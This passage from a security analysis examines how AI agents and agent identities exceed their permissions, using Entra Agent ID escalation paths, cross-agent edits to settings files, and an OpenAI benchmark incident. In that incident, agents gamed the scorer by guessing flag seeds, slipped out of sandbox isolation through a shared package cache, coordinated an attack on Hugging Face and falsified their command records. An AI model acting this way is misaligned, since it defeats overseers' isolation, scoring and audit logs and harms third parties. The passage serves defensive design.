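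This is what one would expect from Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for default deny. Each supplier had forbidden changes to a few files and allowed the rest, and a supplier is unlikely to track every file that another company's agent trusts. Rehberger's most practical suggestion is that agents ask before writing to any file or folder whose name begins with a dot, as the names of many settings files do. This would protect the MCP settings in his example but not `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, the agent instruction files he also lists as targets.

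A list of folders that the agent may write to would be safer but still imperfect, because a developer might reasonably ask an agent to improve the project's `AGENTS.md`. Rehberger also suggests isolating each agent's settings from the others, which a company could do by running the agents under different user accounts.

### One credential for many agents in Microsoft Entra

Microsoft Entra ID is a service in which companies manage accounts and permissions for people and programs. Each company's directory is called a tenant. Entra Agent ID extends the service to AI agents, and Microsoft describes it as generally available. In November 2026, Bertram (2026), in *Entra Agent IDs*, listed four documented paths from an agent to control of a whole tenant. They depend on how four kinds of object fit together:

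| Object | Purpose | Credential |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | Template for one kind of agent | Holds the credentials for all its agents |
| Blueprint principal | Represents the blueprint in one tenant and creates agents there | None |
| Agent identity | The account that an agent uses | None |
| Agent user | Optional extra account, for example for a mailbox | None |

To get a token for an agent, its software signs in with the blueprint's credential and names the agent. It receives an intermediate token, which it exchanges for one in the agent's name. Anyone with the blueprint's credential can therefore act as any of its agents. One blueprint can have up to 250 agent identities in each tenant, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026).

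Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether agent identities have their own credentials. Its page on blueprints says each agent has "its own identity, credentials, and permissions", but also says that administrators configure the credentials on the blueprint. Its page on agent identities says they have no credentials of their own. Compass Security (2026) tried to add credentials directly to an agent identity and couldn't, which supports Bertram's account.

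Ana's company would be at risk if it created the reader, the mailer and a payments agent from one blueprint. The reader's own permissions might cover only invoices, but if its process held the blueprint's credential, an attacker who took over that process could request a token as the payments agent. As with SPIFFE, the company should run the agents separately. It also needs either separate blueprints or a trusted component that holds the credential and requests tokens for the agents.

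A blueprint can also serve many companies. If an outside vendor supplied the mailer through its own blueprint, the vendor would hold the credential, and the mailer's identity and permissions would be in Ana's tenant. Someone who stole the credential from the vendor could act as the mailer at every customer. Datadog compares this to the Midnight Blizzard attack, in which a compromised application in one tenant led to greater privileges in another.

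Microsoft's remedy is to disable the blueprint, which stops every agent under it from signing in. Microsoft's documentation now warns that doing this globally can break agents in other tenants, according to Entra Diff, a site that tracks changes to the documentation. This is a blunt form of revocation, but it is justified when an attacker has the credential, because every agent under the blueprint is then exposed.

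### An administrator role that reached too far

In another of Bertram's paths, an attacker uses ownership of a service principal, the account a program uses in Entra, to add a credential and take over the account. Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* describes such a takeover. Microsoft had created a role for people who manage agents and documented it as limited to agent-related objects. Silverfort found that someone with this role could also become the owner of service principals unrelated to agents, then add a credential and sign in as the program.

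In Silverfort's demonstration, the program had the Global Administrator role, the most powerful in a tenant, so the attacker gained control of the whole tenant. The flaw probably arose because Microsoft had built agent identities on top of service principals, so permission to change an agent's owner also applied to ordinary service principals.

Silverfort reported the problem on 1 March 2026, and Microsoft finished rolling out the fix by 9 April and paid a bounty. The role can no longer change the owners of unrelated programs. The general method still matters because, in Compass's later tests, a blueprint's owner could add credentials to it. Compass did this from a compromised owner's account, then signed in as one of the blueprint's agents. That agent had permission to assign roles, so Compass used it to make the owner a Global Administrator.

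An owner with few rights can gain much greater ones through an account they control, as Zhang does in AWS's example, so restricting only the owner's own account does little to prevent privilege escalation.

### Permissions that Microsoft forgot to block

Microsoft published a list of powerful permissions that it blocks for agents. Bertram calls this an allowlist in the heading of his third path, but agents are eligible for any permission not on the list. An agent has none of these unlisted permissions until an administrator grants them, so grants are default-deny, but the upper limit on what an administrator can grant is default-allow.

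Compass tried to assign 1,041 permissions to an agent identity. Microsoft's system blocked 97 and accepted 944, including six that Compass considered dangerous. For example, it blocked `Application.ReadWrite.All` but accepted `Application.ReadUpdate.All`, which also lets the holder add credentials to other programs. The January 2026 version of Microsoft's list contains none of the six. Most of the 944 may be harmless, so the total is a poor measure of risk, but an attacker needs only one dangerous permission.

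Bertram's fourth path concerns Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, which has its own roles for resources such as machines and storage. Compass found no restriction on assigning these roles, including the powerful Owner role, to agents. Entra's roles are more restricted. An agent can't be a Global Administrator, but it can be an Exchange Administrator and control the company's email system.

Inheritance makes excessive permissions harder to find. If an administrator grants a permission to a blueprint principal and the blueprint makes it inheritable, every agent under the blueprint in that tenant receives it. The permission doesn't appear on the agent's own entry, so an auditor who examines only the agents will miss it. Datadog says inheritance applies to delegated permissions, which an agent uses on behalf of a signed-in person. Compass showed that an agent could also inherit permissions that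 it uses on its own, without acting for a signed-in person.

Compass recommends delegated permissions where possible. These bring agents closer to Red Hat's rule, but they don't suit agents that work overnight with no user present, and they give little protection when the user is an administrator.

### Microsoft's changes in November 2026

Compass also demonstrated an attack in which the attacker creates a blueprint in their own tenant and persuades an administrator in another tenant to consent to it. In Compass's tests, every blueprint principal could create new agents, even if nobody had visibly granted it that right. The attacker could therefore create an agent in the victim's tenant, let it inherit the approved permissions, and use them to add a credential to another program.

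On 4 November, Microsoft began requiring administrators to explicitly grant this right to create agents, with the rollout due to finish late in the month, according to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID Blueprint Registration To Prevent Unauthorized Agent Creation* (Nair, 2026). Bertram's statement on 5 November that nobody could revoke the right was therefore already going out of date. After the rollout, an attacker would also have to get approval for the right, or find an existing agent to use.

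Microsoft also loosened a control by adding a setting, on by default, that lets ordinary users create agent blueprints (Redmond, 2026, *Microsoft to Allow Users to Create Agent Blueprints*). A new blueprint has no powerful permissions, so this isn't an escalation by itself. But if the employee who created it remains its owner, and an administrator later grants its agents wide access, the employee can use that access too. A company should probably turn the setting off, or check who owns a blueprint before granting its agents anything.

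Bertram's controls include using one blueprint for each trust boundary, removing permanent credentials from blueprints, and limiting who can change them. Datadog Security Labs also recommends using fewer secrets. Ana's company could follow this advice by giving the payments agent its own blueprint, with an owner on the security team.

### OpenAI's agents and the shared package repository

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into software through a specified weakness. Each agent ran in its own sandbox and was supposed to have no contact with the others. Many found each other anyway, and some attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examine what happened between 7 and 13 July for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*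 (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

The leak came through Artifactory, an internal repository from which the agents could install software packages. All the agents shared one copy, which didn't separate their activity. Some agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and while looking for a way to cheat, they noticed traces of other agents' downloads in the repository's cache. One agent then began leaving messages there by creating directories, which required only the permissions for installing packages.

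Permission to install packages also let the agents communicate, which gave them more access than OpenAI meant to authorize. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. Reviewing each agent's permissions separately would probably not have revealed the problem, because permission to install a package looks harmless.

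The agents also set up their own delegation chain. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, which often passed on parts of the work. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work from this coordinator, directly or through other agents. Ibrahim and Li's framework would require a person to start the chain, and no person had. But its rules wouldn't have stopped the messages, because the agents passed on information and labour rather than rights, so there was no token whose permissions could be narrowed.

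A weak secret also contributed. To prove it had completed its task, an agent submitted a "flag", a piece of data from the target. The benchmark generated flags with an HMAC, the same kind of function that protects macaroons. An HMAC is secure only if attackers can't guess its secret input. The agents worked out the method, and one confirmed that the default seed produced the correct flag for its target.

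The agents believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the flag. The investigators concluded that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. As the investigators understand it, OpenAI hadn't implemented the check that the agents were trying to defeat. The agents that joined the attack recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks, so a written limit on the task was not enough to stop them.

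Some agents also falsified their own records by running one command while appearing to run another. The investigators found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. An audit log is therefore more reliable if the enforcement point writes it to a location the agents can't reach.

The investigators had six days at OpenAI and used AI agents to read much of the material, though they describe the agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact confidential information, but the investigators say they noted any other removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. Their investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned fixes or a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The obvious fix for the message board would be to give each agent a separate cache, or to use a repository that serves a fixed set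 of packages and stores nothing an agent sends.

### Why these cases give no rate

These cases can't be used to calculate a leak rate because they provide neither a count of leaks nor a count of the systems or tasks in which a leak could have occurred. The researchers chose products they expected to be interesting, and nobody published the attacks that failed. Except for the Hugging Face break-in, the main findings are demonstrations, so they don't show how often criminals use the same methods.

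The disclosed cases are hard to count. ServiceNow called its agents' behaviour intended. Microsoft gave Rehberger's finding a low priority but fixed Silverfort's, so a count of fixed bugs would include only Silverfort's. Rehberger and Kaplan separately found the same technique, while Bertram's single article covers four paths. The Hugging Face case could count as one incident or as 700, one for each agent that misused its access.

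About 99% of the customer tenants Silverfort examined had at least one privileged service principal, and slightly more than half used agent identities. Few of these customers used the faulty role, and the figures measure exposure, so they aren't evidence that anyone exploited it.

Companies may also keep incidents private or fail to notice them. According to The Decoder, METR documented dozens more cases of agents misbehaving at the major AI companies and wants companies to log such incidents systematically. Consistent logs would help, provided they also recorded how many agents ran and what access they had.

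### Which defences would have helped?

The judgements below are inferences from the published accounts. None of these cases included a test with all three defences in place. "Prevented" means only that the attack would have failed by the route described, and an attacker might have found another.

| Case | Workload identity | Default deny | Attenuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow: a ticket recruits a second agent | Missed, because both agents were genuine | Prevented, if the ticket agent could contact no other agent | Prevented, if the rights passed on covered only the ticket being sorted |
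| Copilot changes Claude Code's settings | Missed, because the file doesn't prove who changed it | Limited, if Copilot could write only to listed folders | Missed, because Copilot passed on no rights |
| Entra: an attacker obtains a blueprint's credential | Limited, if each agent had its own key | Limited to the rights of that blueprint's agents | Missed, because the attacker can request a new token for any agent |
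| Entra: the agent administrator takes over other programs | Missed, because the administrator's account was genuine | Missed, because a faulty rule allowed the change | Prevented, if nobody could take over an account with more rights than their own |
| Entra: an agent receives a dangerous permission | Missed, because the agent was genuine | Prevented, if Microsoft listed safe permissions instead of blocked ones | Limited, if the agent could act only within a user's rights |
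| OpenAI: agents send messages through the repository | Limited, if the repository used the identities to separate their caches | Prevented, if agents could request only listed packages and write nothing | Missed, because the messages carried no rights |

The entry for the blueprint's credential depends on how an attacker gets the credential. Replacing a stored secret with short-lived proof from an attested program would leave less to steal, but it would not stop an owner from adding a new secret. Datadog Security Labs describes a similar scenario, in which an attacker takes over an agent administrator's account and adds a credential to a blueprint.

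The OpenAI entry covers only the message board. Without the board, the agents couldn't have coordinated through that repository, but a single agent might still have attacked Hugging Face. Preventing that would have required limiting which outside systems each agent could reach, whether directly or through an internal service that made connections for it.
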